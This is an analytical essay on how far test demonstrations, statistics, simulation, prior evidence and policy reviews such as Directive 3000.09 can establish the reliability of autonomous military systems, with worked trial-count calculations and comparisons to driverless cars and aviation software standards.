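A demonstration is evidence about one version of the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that tests can support a claim about reliability only if they used the same version that the claim covers. It says that carrying over results from earlier versions is likely to be infeasible for machine-learning components, because engineers cannot explain the models well enough. The Department of Defense expects some systems to receive updates weekly or even daily, so the version demonstrated at level 7 could be replaced before the assessors finish their report.

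An update can improve a system's performance in one setting and worsen it in another. After Liezenga and colleagues gave their detectors further training on drone footage of Chinese cities and suburbs, the detectors became better at finding people and vehicles from the air but worse at finding them from the ground. A tester who repeated only the aerial trials would have reported an improvement.

Some systems may also learn while in service, though the department says this is not yet widespread. It calls test results for such a system "only a snapshot". In its example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Nobody ordered this change, and it might be barely perceptible, but it could matter a great deal in a ploughed field. Such a system can also lose its ability to handle rare but important situations as everyday experience displaces its original training,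 a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

An army could keep the test evidence valid by freezing the software, but known faults would remain and the enemy could study a system that does not change. The department therefore lists failure to update as a risk.

### New missions and an enemy who adapts

Soldiers often use equipment for jobs that its designers never planned. According to the Department of Defense, the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb was meant for fixed targets such as buildings. When crews needed to hit moving vehicles, they worked out how to do it with the same bomb. They could practise, see what went wrong and adjust. An autonomous system has no crew continuously doing this, so the department expects testers will have to establish whether a new use works.

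The change in mission can be modest. A GPS-guided aircraft designed for low-intensity conflict may have to do the same surveillance against an enemy who jams GPS. A vehicle built for well-marked American roads may be sent to the United Kingdom, where traffic drives on the left, or to a place with unmarked roads. In each case the machine is the same and its record of successful demonstrations looks as good as before, even though the conditions have changed.

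Enemies deliberately change the conditions in which a system has to work. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Michigan Public (2025) that drone warfare in Ukraine typically evolves every three to four months. At that pace, a year-old demonstration would be three or four rounds of adaptation out of date.

An opponent also makes trial statistics less reliable because, unlike the weather, it will look for a drone's weak points and repeat whatever works. If one camouflage pattern appears in 1% of test images and always defeats the recognition software, it lowers the drone's accuracy in the trial by only one percentage point, but the enemy can then paint that pattern on every vehicle.

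Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the enemy camouflages them. He considers it effective in large offensives, where targets are in the open. This is one manufacturer's account, not a controlled measurement, but he has a commercial interest in the technology and so little reason to understate its performance. Testers would struggle to reproduce such conditions in advance, since likely enemies hide their tactics and try to mislead observers about them.

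### What counts as working

Testers can say that a system worked only if someone has defined what it should do. The Department of Defense finds that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or untestable. In its example, engineers want a robot arm to pick up a tool without hitting anything else. A rule that the arm must not touch objects also forbids it to touch the tool. A list of objects to avoid cannot include everything that might turn up in the workspace. If the engineers keep adding detail, they eventually dictate every movement and leave nothing for the autonomy to do. If they delete whatever seems untestable, the requirement becomes too general to design from.

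Judging whether a demonstration succeeded is especially hard for a weapon, because the right action depends heavily on the circumstances. A drone that turns back when it loses its radio link may be behaving correctly near a town but failing its mission over an enemy airfield. Planners traditionally do not write down many of these expectations, because human crews can infer them. When the requirement does not cover a case, somebody has to decide after the trial whether the drone succeeded, and that person may work for its developer.

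More testing does not solve this problem. Two assessors could watch the same hundred flights and count different numbers of failures.

### How different conventional weapons are

Armies have long fielded weapons that share many of these problems. The Department of Defense says that the difficulty of achieving adequate test coverage is "not unique to autonomous systems". Armies fire ordinary missiles in weather conditions that nobody tested, engineers update ordinary software, and enemies learn to defeat ordinary weapons. Borsari (2024) found in *Russia’s Shahed-type drones are losing their bite in Ukraine* that Ukrainian air defenders had become better at shooting down these attack drones, which generally fly to preset coordinates. The drones' early successes were a poor guide to later results, for reasons that had little to do with machine learning.

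An experienced missile tester would recognise the problems posed by the number of operating conditions, updates by engineers, changing missions, adapting enemies and vague requirements. In these respects, autonomous systems differ from conventional ones only in degree. The difference can still be large, because an operator absorbs much of the variation in a conventional system.

The lack of a human operator comes closer to making autonomous systems different in kind. An army can test a crewed vehicle and its driver separately, and what it knows about drivers carries over from one vehicle to the next. In an autonomous vehicle, the judgement is part of the system being tested, and evidence about it may not carry over even to the next software version. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a homing missile also has no operator after launch. But a person has usually chosen the missile's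 target and when to fire, and it flies alone for minutes at most. A drone that searches for its own targets for hours leaves far more decisions to the software.

Learned components are fundamentally different from a shell or a gearbox, whose behaviour between two tested conditions engineers can usually calculate. They differ less from other complex software, which the department says can be nearly impossible to analyse comprehensively even without machine learning. Ordinary code can also fail abruptly on an unexpected input, but programmers can often trace the failure to particular lines and correct them, which is much harder with a neural network. A system that learns in service differs more clearly from conventional weapons, because engineers may never have tested the version in the field.

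A system can be very effective even if a demonstration is weak evidence about it. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukrainian drones with AI guidance were three or four times as likely to hit their targets as remote-controlled ones. Those drones steer themselves only on the final approach, so the software has a narrow task and a pilot still does much of the observing. A robot truck that shuttles between two warehouses on a fenced base also has a narrow task. Testers could cover most of the situations it will face, and ten successful runs in varied weather might be almost as informative as they would be for a truck with a driver.

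## How many trials a numerical standard would need

A standard for autonomous systems could state a minimum reliability and the confidence with which a test must show it. Elementary statistics then gives the number of successful trials needed, provided the trials are a fair sample of real use. A modest standard requires dozens. The number rises steeply as the tolerated failure rate falls, and for the rarest and worst failures no test programme could run enough trials.

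### From reliability and confidence to a number of trials

Suppose an army wants a robot truck that completes at least 95% of its missions. It needs a test that a truck just below this standard would rarely pass by luck. Such a truck's chance of completing n missions in a row is about 0.95ⁿ. For ten missions that is 60%, so ten successful runs show very little. For 59 missions it is just under 5%, and a worse truck would have an even smaller chance. If the army accepts only trucks that complete 59 missions out of 59, a truck below the standard will pass less than one time in twenty. Passing this test shows 95% reliability at 95% confidence.

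For any reliability R and confidence level C, Rⁿ must be no larger than 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives the number of failure-free trials:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up

With R and C both at 0.95, this is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, which rounds up to 59. At 95% confidence, a good shortcut is to divide three by the tolerated failure rate (3 / 0.05 = 60).

If the army accepts one failure, it has to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none. The condition for 95% reliability becomes 0.95ⁿ + n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05, and the smallest n that satisfies it is 93. The table gives the number of trials needed at 95% confidence.

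| Reliability to show | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. An army might therefore need very different numbers of trials for different kinds of failure. It could perhaps accept a drone that turns back on one mission in twenty, but not one that attacks the wrong vehicle that often. To show that unintended engagements happen on fewer than one mission in 10,000, it would need 29,956 missions without an unintended engagement.

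The army has to fix the number of failures it will accept before testing starts. Suppose it plans for 59 trials, sees one failure and then extends the series to 93. A truck with exactly 95% reliability would then have two chances to pass, and would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

A strict test also rejects good systems. A truck with 99% reliability, well above the standard, has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 missions. Its manufacturer would prefer a longer test that allows a few failures, because that separates good trucks from bad ones more accurately. Either test identifies bad trucks early, since a truck that fails on 20% of its missions will, on average, first fail on its fifth mission.

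### Twenty missions by an uncrewed boat

If an uncrewed boat completes 20 demonstration missions without a failure, the missions show at 95% confidence only that its reliability is at least about 86%. This bound comes from solving Rⁿ = 0.05 for the reliability R with n = 20, which gives 0.861. A boat that fails on 13.9% of its missions would still have a 5% chance of completing all 20.

The boat may well be much better than that. A boat with 99.9% reliability would also usually produce twenty successes. The demonstration can't distinguish between the two, and a navy deciding whether to send a hundred boats through a shipping lane would want to know which kind it has.

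The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound, though it is easy to misread as the probability that this particular boat is at least 86% reliable.

A lower confidence level gives a higher reliability figure for the same missions, so a reliability figure without its confidence level is close to meaningless. At 50% confidence, the boat's 20 successes show a reliability of about 97%, and a manufacturer could truthfully advertise that figure. Carmakers sometimes use 50% confidence for vehicle components, according to *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016).

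### When the assumptions fail

The 86% figure is valid only if the missions are independent of one another, the software stays the same, and the missions come from the mix of conditions that the boat will meet in service.

Independence fails when something makes several missions succeed or fail together. If the navy runs four missions a day for five days, and each day's weather decides how all four turn out, it has only five independent trials. Five successes show a reliability of only about 55%. Software failures often cluster like this. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* gives several causes, such as a first error that makes the next more likely by corrupting the program's internal state, or a sudden change in road conditions that leads a driverless car into a series of mistakes.

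The paper also shows that, in some cases, an assessor who doubts that trials are independent should be less confident after a perfect record than after one with a few failures. A long unbroken run could come from a very reliable system, but it could also come from one whose successes and failures both arrive in long streaks. A few isolated failures are evidence against such streaks. If the assessor starts with too little confidence in the system, more successes will eventually reduce that confidence, and the paper calls such testing futile.

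Changing the software reduces the number of missions that count. If engineers revised the boat's navigation code after the twelfth mission, only eight missions tested the current version, and eight successes show a reliability of about 69%. The engineers may have good reason to think the revision was harmless or an improvement, but the formula doesn't include that evidence.

If the missions don't represent real use, the bound applies only to the conditions the navy sampled. Suppose all 20 took place in calm water and a quarter of the missions in service will be in rough water. The trials don't rule out the boat failing every time in rough water, so the bound for service as a whole falls to about 65%. More missions in calm water would raise it to 75% at most.

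The assumption that trials are a random sample of wartime conditions is the hardest to satisfy, because an autonomous system can meet billions of combinations of conditions and nobody knows how often each would occur in a future war. A navy can spread its trials over different days and freeze the software for a few months, but neither step makes the trials a random sample of future battles.

### Software that lives depend on

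NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied this kind of reasoning to systems such as flight controls in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They used the usual requirement for such systems, a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. At one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, the average time to a failure is about ten billion hours. A single test unit would run for an average of more than 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 units running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

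Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs rarely. If a program handles one input a month and testers can try ten a second, the expected wait for a failure is 16 days. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers have almost no idle time to skip. They also have to check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

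These figures assume a constant chance of failure per input. If that chance varies during a mission, testers have to estimate a separate rate for each phase, which is harder.

Few people would require a scout drone to be as reliable as an airliner's flight controls, and the paper's argument does not apply to a requirement of 95% or 99%. Ashmore, who worked at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that the levels engineers can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". An army could plausibly measure how often a drone completes its mission, but it would struggle to measure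 how often the drone kills the wrong person if such errors are as rare as they should be.

### Test driving

Kalra and Paddock, of the US research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers, or safer. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile is a trial, the formula for failure-free trials gives the first row of the table. The other rows cover more realistic tests, in which failures happen and testers try to measure the failure rate or show an improvement over human drivers. All the figures in the table are for 95% confidence.

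| What the test has to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Size of the rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Google's fleet at the time had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before releasing the cars, and that some uncertainty would remain even with other methods.

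The last row depends heavily on the size of the improvement. If the cars' death rate were only 5% lower than that of human drivers, showing the difference would take 215 billion miles. A large improvement takes far fewer miles to show, as with the driverless taxis that have since come into service.

### What a large civilian fleet can measure

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Earlier that year its fleet was covering more than four million miles a week, according to Waymo. At that rate it would have passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in early July.

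The company has enough miles to measure injuries well. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction was 95%, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. These are the company's own calculations, but it publishes the data behind them and its methods have passed peer review.

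The reduction in injuries was visible long before this. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison that found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles. Researchers can make such comparisons only for companies that publish their mileage.

Waymo says even this fleet has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths in the areas it serves. The total of 275 million would have been enough only if nobody had died and the software had stayed the same. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimates that the company's cars drove about 116 million miles in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, using three versions of the software. Waymo pools the miles from its releases because splitting them would weaken the statistics. Pooling is reasonable for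 estimating the service's overall effect, but it provides less evidence about the latest version. The cities also get almost no snow, so 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in it.

An army with 50 robot trucks, each driving 100 miles every day, would cover about 1.8 million miles a year, less than half of what the taxi fleet covers in a week. Assuming no injuries and no software updates, the army would need just over two years to show an injury rate no worse than that of American drivers in 2013. It would need about 150 years to show the same for deaths. Most forces have fewer autonomous vehicles than that and use them less, and a weapon that destroys itself on impact allows only one trial per unit.

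The taxi company also has a good benchmark, because police forces record crashes and states estimate how far people drive. To compare a drone's choice of targets with soldiers' choices, an army would first have to build a similar record for the soldiers.

### Simulation

Testers can run simulated missions by the million. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven 20 million on real roads. The Department of Defense recommends simulation for covering a wide range of conditions, including dangerous ones, but to complement live tests, not replace them. It advises testers to run the system's actual software in the simulator, and to use government-owned simulators so that the developer is not evaluating its own work.

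Waves, sensor noise and other vessels may behave differently in a simulator than at sea, a mismatch the department calls the "reality gap". Some decision software also runs properly only at normal speed, which removes much of the advantage of a simulator.

Testers can correct for the gap between simulated and live results by running some missions both ways. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a method called prediction-powered inference. Testers run many simulated missions and a few live ones, each with a simulated twin. They then adjust the success rate from the larger simulated set by the average difference between the live missions and their twins.

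Suppose the boat succeeds on 97% of 1,000 simulated missions. On another 40 missions that the navy runs both ways, it succeeds 39 times in the simulator and 37 times at sea. The simulator overstated the success rate by two missions in 40, or five percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 92%. If the mission that failed in the simulator also failed at sea, this estimate is about as precise as one from 57 live missions. The simulator therefore saves 17 trials at sea, which is useful but far fewer than the 1,000 missions simulated. The saving increases as simulated results track real ones more closely, and is zero if the two are unrelated.

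*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same method to robots that handle objects, because real trials alone are too few to give stable averages. In both papers, the live and simulated trials have to come from the same mix of conditions. The method corrects for flaws in the simulator, but the navy still has to choose which sea conditions to simulate.

High reliability is harder to show this way. If all 20 of the boat's live missions succeed and so do their simulated twins, the 20 pairs without a disagreement support the same statistical bound as 20 missions without a failure. At 95% confidence, the simulator could still be missing a real failure on up to about 14% of missions. To show that it misses one on fewer than 1% of missions, without relying on other evidence about the simulator, the navy would need 299 paired live missions, the same number it would need to show 99% reliability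 without a simulator.

Engineers have other evidence, such as the physics of the hull and tests of each sensor, so a simulator of a well-understood machine can deserve considerable trust. There is much less reason to trust a simulator of the behaviour of crowds or an enemy.

### Designed experiments and searches for failure

Testers can also learn more from each live trial by choosing its conditions carefully. Suppose the navy wants to know how the boat copes with high waves, darkness, heavy traffic and jamming of satellite navigation. If it runs four trials in easy conditions and four more with each difficulty added on its own, it needs 20 trials. In a designed experiment, it can vary all four conditions at once over eight trials, with each condition present in four and absent in the other four, so that every trial provides information about every condition.

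With only eight trials, the navy can't distinguish trouble caused by the combination of jamming and darkness from trouble caused by the combination of heavy traffic and high waves. It has to assume that such combined effects are small, or run more trials to separate them. The assumption is risky for learned software, because an unusual combination of conditions may be what causes it to fail.

The Department of Defense requires scientific test design and recommends sequential testing, in which earlier results determine what to test next. These techniques efficiently show which conditions matter, but they don't directly give the failure rate in service, because testers choose the conditions rather than sampling them at random from those expected in service. If half the trials involved jamming but only one mission in fifty will, the navy has to reweight the results, and it still doesn't have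 the mix of conditions it needs to do that.

A search for failure boundaries is even more selective. Software searches a simulation for conditions where a small change causes a large change in behaviour. If the simulated boat copes with one-metre waves and capsizes in two-metre waves, the program can try 1.5 metres, then 1.25 or 1.75, halving the gap each time. After five such runs, the program has located the limit to within about three centimetres, if there is only one limit. The testers can then run their live trials near that limit.

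Searching for failures in simulation is probably the best way to find out where a system should not go, and that knowledge may be more useful to a commander than an average failure rate. But the number of failures found can't serve as a rate, because the program was searching for them. An unsuccessful search doesn't show that failures are rare either, because the search depends, as the department notes, on a sufficiently representative model. A boundary that exists at sea but not in the simulator will stay hidden.

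### Prior evidence

The formula for n ignores what engineers already know about a boat before its trials from analysing the design, testing the parts and perhaps building similar boats. Researchers concluded in the 1990s that substantial confidence in very high levels of safety in civil aviation has to come partly from something other than observed safe operation, and *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) repeats this conclusion.

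Bayesian statistics can include such evidence. Before the test, an assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and the results then raise or lower those probabilities. The outcome is a direct statement about this boat, such as a 95% probability that its reliability is at least 95%. This differs from a 95% confidence level, although people often treat the two alike.

Choosing the starting probabilities is difficult. Assessors often use a mathematically convenient curve, which may imply beliefs that nobody holds or could defend. This choice hardly matters when the data contain many failures, but it can determine the answer when there are few or none. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, propose asking the assessor for only one limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that this boat is at least 99% reliable".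 The calculation then uses the most pessimistic set of beliefs consistent with that statement.

For a test without failures the arithmetic is short. In the most pessimistic case, the boat is either exactly 99% reliable or just below the 95% that the navy requires. Each success favours the better boat by a factor of 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04. The navy needs odds of 19 to 1 to reach a probability of 95%, so the number of trials depends on the odds at the start:

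| Confidence before the test that reliability is at least 99% | Failure-free trials to reach 95% probability that reliability is at least 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 72 |
| 80% | 38 |
| 90% | 19 |

With strong prior evidence, the boat's 20 missions would be enough. With weak prior evidence, the navy needs more than the 59 trials given by the ordinary formula, because the method uses the most pessimistic assumptions about anything the assessor did not specify.

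The main question is whether anyone can justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks proved free of safety faults in long use. They are most hopeful about simple safety devices that contain no machine learning, such as a monitor that brings a car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify such a device by established methods and keep it unchanged while the rest of the software changes. Such a monitor could support high prior confidence that a boat won't ram a pier. It would give less support to a claim that a drone picks the right targets, because recognising a wrong target is as hard as picking the right one.

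Under the same approach, trials of an old version can still provide some evidence about an update if an assessor can show good reason to believe the update is no worse. Earlier trials can also count after a system moves to a place with easier conditions. Both arguments are weaker in war, where an enemy is trying to make conditions harder, and for learned software, where an update can improve performance on one task and worsen it on another.

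The Department of Defense recommends Bayesian methods for combining prior knowledge with new data, but it does not say how strong the prior evidence should be. Programme managers who are short of time would be tempted to set a generous prior, since raising it from 80% to 90% halves the number of trials. The navy could guard against this by having independent assessors record the prior and their reasons for it before the first mission.

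### Reliability growth curves

During development, engineers fix the faults they find and test again, so the failure rate should fall. A reliability growth curve is a line fitted to that decline. Engineers extend it to estimate how reliable the latest version is, or when the system will be good enough, without testing each version from scratch. For autonomous systems, the department suggests plotting major and minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions.

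Its guidebook lists several limits. Engineers may choose an unsuitable curve, estimate its parameters badly or overlook its assumptions. A simple curve may not suit a complex system. Most of these models also do not account for changes in the environment, which may be the most serious limit for a military system. If a truck is always tested on the same track, engineers will gradually remove the faults that the track exposes and the curve will improve, but it will not predict how the truck will perform in a different country.

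Butler and Finelli tried the method on data from an earlier experiment. As programmers removed bugs from one program, its chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to about 0.08% after the sixth. A straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the six points fairly well. Butler and Finelli extended the line and predicted that the program would reach the standard for flight controls once programmers had removed 23 bugs. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing, because by then the program would almost never fail.

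The same data show how much the prediction depends on the choice of curve. Extending the line gave a failure rate after the next fix of about a twelfth of the last measured value, although each of the previous three fixes had cut the rate by less than half. The line did not reflect this slowdown because it was drawn through all six points, and the second and third fixes had cut the rate sharply.

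Growth curves are more useful for planning. They show a manager whether a programme is falling behind and roughly how much more testing to budget for. Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction for driverless cars. They consider it reasonable to plan tests by extrapolating how often human drivers will have to take over, but not to judge a car's safety that way. A growth curve assumes that the next fix will help about as much as earlier ones did, but the version an army puts into service could be one that a fix made worse.

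## Why no authority has set a number

An army could set a modest standard now, such as requiring a robot truck to complete 59 successful missions in a row. American policy contains no such requirement for autonomous systems in general, whether at level 8, level 9 or fielding.

Individual programmes may still set numerical requirements, such as that a drone must complete 90% of its sorties or that a detector may miss at most one mine in 20. Many requirements documents are secret, so outsiders can't tell how common or demanding such figures are. But no general rule says that autonomy rated at level 8 or 9 must succeed at a stated rate, in stated conditions and with a stated confidence.

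The closest thing to an exception is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the "establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. But the phrase appears in a sentence about research priorities, alongside new methods of testing, which suggests that the department had yet to set the thresholds in 2023. It does not appear to have published any since, though it could have set some in secret.

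Other authorities set numbers for machines that may be autonomous. NATO's airworthiness requirements for light uncrewed aircraft limit the rate of catastrophic failures per flight hour, and Britain's military aviation regulator has targets for how rarely a technical fault should destroy an aircraft. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for car electronics, allows the most critical functions about one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours. These rules cover machines that break or crash. A drone could meet all of them and still attack an ambulance, because its airframe and circuits may be working perfectly when its software mistakes the ambulance for a missile launcher.

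There are four plausible explanations for the lack of a general number, and more than one could be true.

### A scale of maturity

NASA designed readiness levels to show how far a technology has developed. Adding a success rate would combine two measurements in one number. If a drone were stuck at level 7, its manager could no longer tell from the rating whether engineers had yet to finish the final version or had finished it and found that it failed too often, and those problems need different remedies.

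The scale may also be poorly suited to setting a number for autonomy in particular. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) points out that engineers can follow ordinary space hardware through the levels by tangible measures such as size, weight and power. Autonomy, however, consists of decisions that have to be right in a wide range of circumstances that nobody has fully described. The existing levels also rest on the assumption that a human controller brings values and an understanding of context.

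All this explains why the definitions of levels 7 to 9 contain no number, but not why no other document gives one. The Pentagon could write a separate rule on performance, just as it has separate scales for manufacturing and for users.

Maturity and performance partly overlap, because a system must meet its requirements, including any failure rate among them, to reach NASA's level 9. An authority that wanted numbers could require every programme to include a failure rate in its requirements, without changing the scale.

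### One number for every weapon

An acceptable failure rate depends on where a weapon is used, what it can do and what would happen without it. Suppose recognition software finds 95% of tanks and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. If it searches a column of 900 tanks and 100 civilian lorries, it will pick out about 855 tanks and probably no lorries. If it searches a motorway where ten tanks are hidden among 9,990 civilian vehicles, it will pick out nine or ten tanks and about ten civilian vehicles. A rule that capped the error rate at one in 1,000 would allow both missions, even though about half the attacks on the motorway would hit civilian vehicles.

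The choice of unit matters too. A drone that circles for 20 hours before each attack could hit the wrong target in one attack out of 50 and still average only one mistake per 1,000 flight hours. By that measure, it could look safer than a drone that attacks every hour, even if the second drone chose its targets far more accurately.

The acceptable error rate also depends on the alternative to using the weapon. If a ship's crew has seconds to stop an incoming missile, an automatic gun that sometimes fires at the wrong object may be much safer than no gun. A drone looking for vehicles to attack can usually fly home without firing. Pentagon policy already treats the two cases differently. It exempts supervised systems from its most senior reviews if they defend ships and bases against sudden attacks by missiles and other objects.

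Space agencies have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Hobbs and colleagues note that two missions may tolerate different risks of failure. Engineers can respond by giving operators several modes with different safety margins, or by verifying the system more rigorously for the mission that tolerates less risk.

This is a good argument against setting a single number, but a weak one against setting several. An authority could set different limits for different uses, or it could let each programme choose the value and standardise only the form: a maximum failure rate, the unit, the conditions and the confidence level. The motorway example would then support a stricter requirement for motorways.

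### Hazard probabilities in military safety

The Pentagon already treats accident risks differently depending on their severity. Under its safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, engineers rate each hazard by how bad the resulting mishap would be and how likely it is. A mishap is "catastrophic" if it could kill someone or cause at least $10 million in damage, among other criteria. The standard describes the probability levels in words, and an appendix suggests figures for them. The last column of the table gives the resulting risk for a catastrophic mishap.

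| Probability level | Suggested chance over the life of one item | Risk if catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 10% or more | High |
| Probable | 1% to 10% | High |
| Occasional | 0.1% to 1% | High |
| Remote | One in a million to 0.1% | Serious |
| Improbable | Less than one in a million | Medium |

These ratings determine how senior an official must accept the risk, but none of them forbids an army to field a system. Under Pentagon acquisition policy, a programme manager can accept a medium risk, the executive above the manager can accept a serious one, and the service's top acquisition official can accept a high one.

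The figures are also less strict than they look. A drone with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a bystander during its life would be in the "remote" row, but an army that bought 10,000 of them should expect about one such death.

Even so, the standard attaches a procedure to each range of probability, which lets a military use numbers across very different equipment without setting the same limit for a truck and a torpedo. Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to follow this standard for system safety, and an attack on the wrong person seems to fit the standard's definition of a mishap, which covers unintentional death. But the standard handles software differently, for reasons that also come up in civil aviation, so its probability scale may not cover unintended engagements.

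### A number that nobody could check

Testing can't produce enough evidence to verify a strict limit on the failures that matter most. Even a limit of one unintended engagement in 10,000 missions would take nearly 30,000 missions without one to verify. If officials demanded such a limit anyway, programmes would have to give up or claim a precision they didn't have.

Civil aviation seems to be a counterexample to this argument, because for decades it has used a number that Butler and Finelli showed is far too small to verify by testing. American and European regulators expect each failure that could cause a catastrophe, usually the loss of an airliner with multiple deaths, to have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less.

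When regulators set the failure limit for airliners, these aircraft were having about one serious accident per million flight hours. System failures caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per ten million hours, and regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. They then made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an airliner has about 100 potential catastrophic failures, and divided the allowed rate equally among them, which limited each to one per billion flight hours.

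Targets are looser for less severe failures and for small aircraft. For the simplest single-engine aeroplanes, American regulators have accepted one catastrophic failure of a given kind per million hours.

Manufacturers rely mainly on analysis to show that they meet the target. If each of three hydraulic systems fails about once in 1,000 hours, and nothing makes them fail together, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours (1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000). Engineers can measure a rate of one failure in 1,000 hours on a test bench, so they don't need to fly an aircraft for a billion hours. The calculation depends on the systems failing independently, so safety assessors spend much of their time looking for a single event, such as a burst engine, that could disable all three.

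This method doesn't work for software. Three computers running the same program will make the same mistake at the same moment, so the second and third add almost no protection against it. A program also doesn't wear out at a rate engineers can measure on a bench. Regulators concluded that engineers could not feasibly work out how many errors remain in finished software.

Aviation regulates how developers write and check software. The main standard, DO-178C, sets more objectives for programs whose failure would have worse consequences.

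| Worst effect of a failure | Target for the failure, per flight hour | Objectives for the software |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | One in a billion | 71 |
| Hazardous | One in 10 million | 69 |
| Major | One in 100,000 | 62 |

The objectives include tracing each requirement to the code that carries it out and having someone other than the programmer check the result. At the strictest level, tests must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program lowers the landing gear only when the aircraft is slow and low, testers must show that changing the speed alone changes the outcome, and that changing the height alone does too. Meeting all 71 objectives does not establish a failure rate of one in a billion, and regulators treat the work as sufficient without assigning any rate.

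MIL-STD-882E similarly warns against estimating a software function's failure probability from historical data, and replaces the probability with how much control the software has. The categories run from no effect on safety to "autonomous", where the software controls something dangerous and nobody has time to step in. For autonomous software that could cause a death, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, then run in-depth safety tests. If they skip that work, they must record the risk as high.

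Both fields therefore set numbers for hardware but prescribe a programme of work for software. This supports the argument that a strict number could not be verified, because software makes an autonomous weapon's decisions. It also undermines the case for simply adopting aviation's figure of one in a billion.

Rigorous development may offer less reassurance for an autonomous weapon than for an airliner. A reviewer can find the lines of ordinary code that lower the landing gear, but in a neural network that recognises tanks, no particular line corresponds to the requirement to spare ambulances. The network consists largely of multiplications and additions, and processing a single picture may use nearly all of them. Testers could therefore run almost every line with one photograph and learn very little about which other pictures the network gets wrong.

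But the argument applies only to strict numbers. An authority could set a testable limit on ordinary failures, such as drones that turn back or miss their target, and deal with the rarest failures by other means. The main danger is that people would misread the limit. A drone that met a 95% requirement for mission completion might become known as "95% safe", even though nobody had measured how often it attacked the wrong target.

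### Review in place of a number

Under Directive 3000.09, senior Pentagon officials review each new autonomous weapon twice. Before formal development starts, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research.

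In the first review, officials check whether the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request operator input. They consider the risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and the plans for testing. In the second review, they examine the results of tests under realistic conditions, including actions an enemy might take. By then the programme must have a way to monitor the weapon in service and must have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

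An approved weapon may need both reviews again if engineers substantially change its algorithms, if the army wants to use it on new missions, in new places or against new targets, or if the enemy's likely countermeasures change enough. Repeating the reviews deals directly with several of the reasons why an old demonstration may provide little evidence about a new version.

Several kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews. Besides supervised defensive systems, these include weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected and some non-lethal weapons, such as jammers used against equipment. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. A separate part of the directive requires rigorous and realistic testing, even for weapons that do not go through the reviews.

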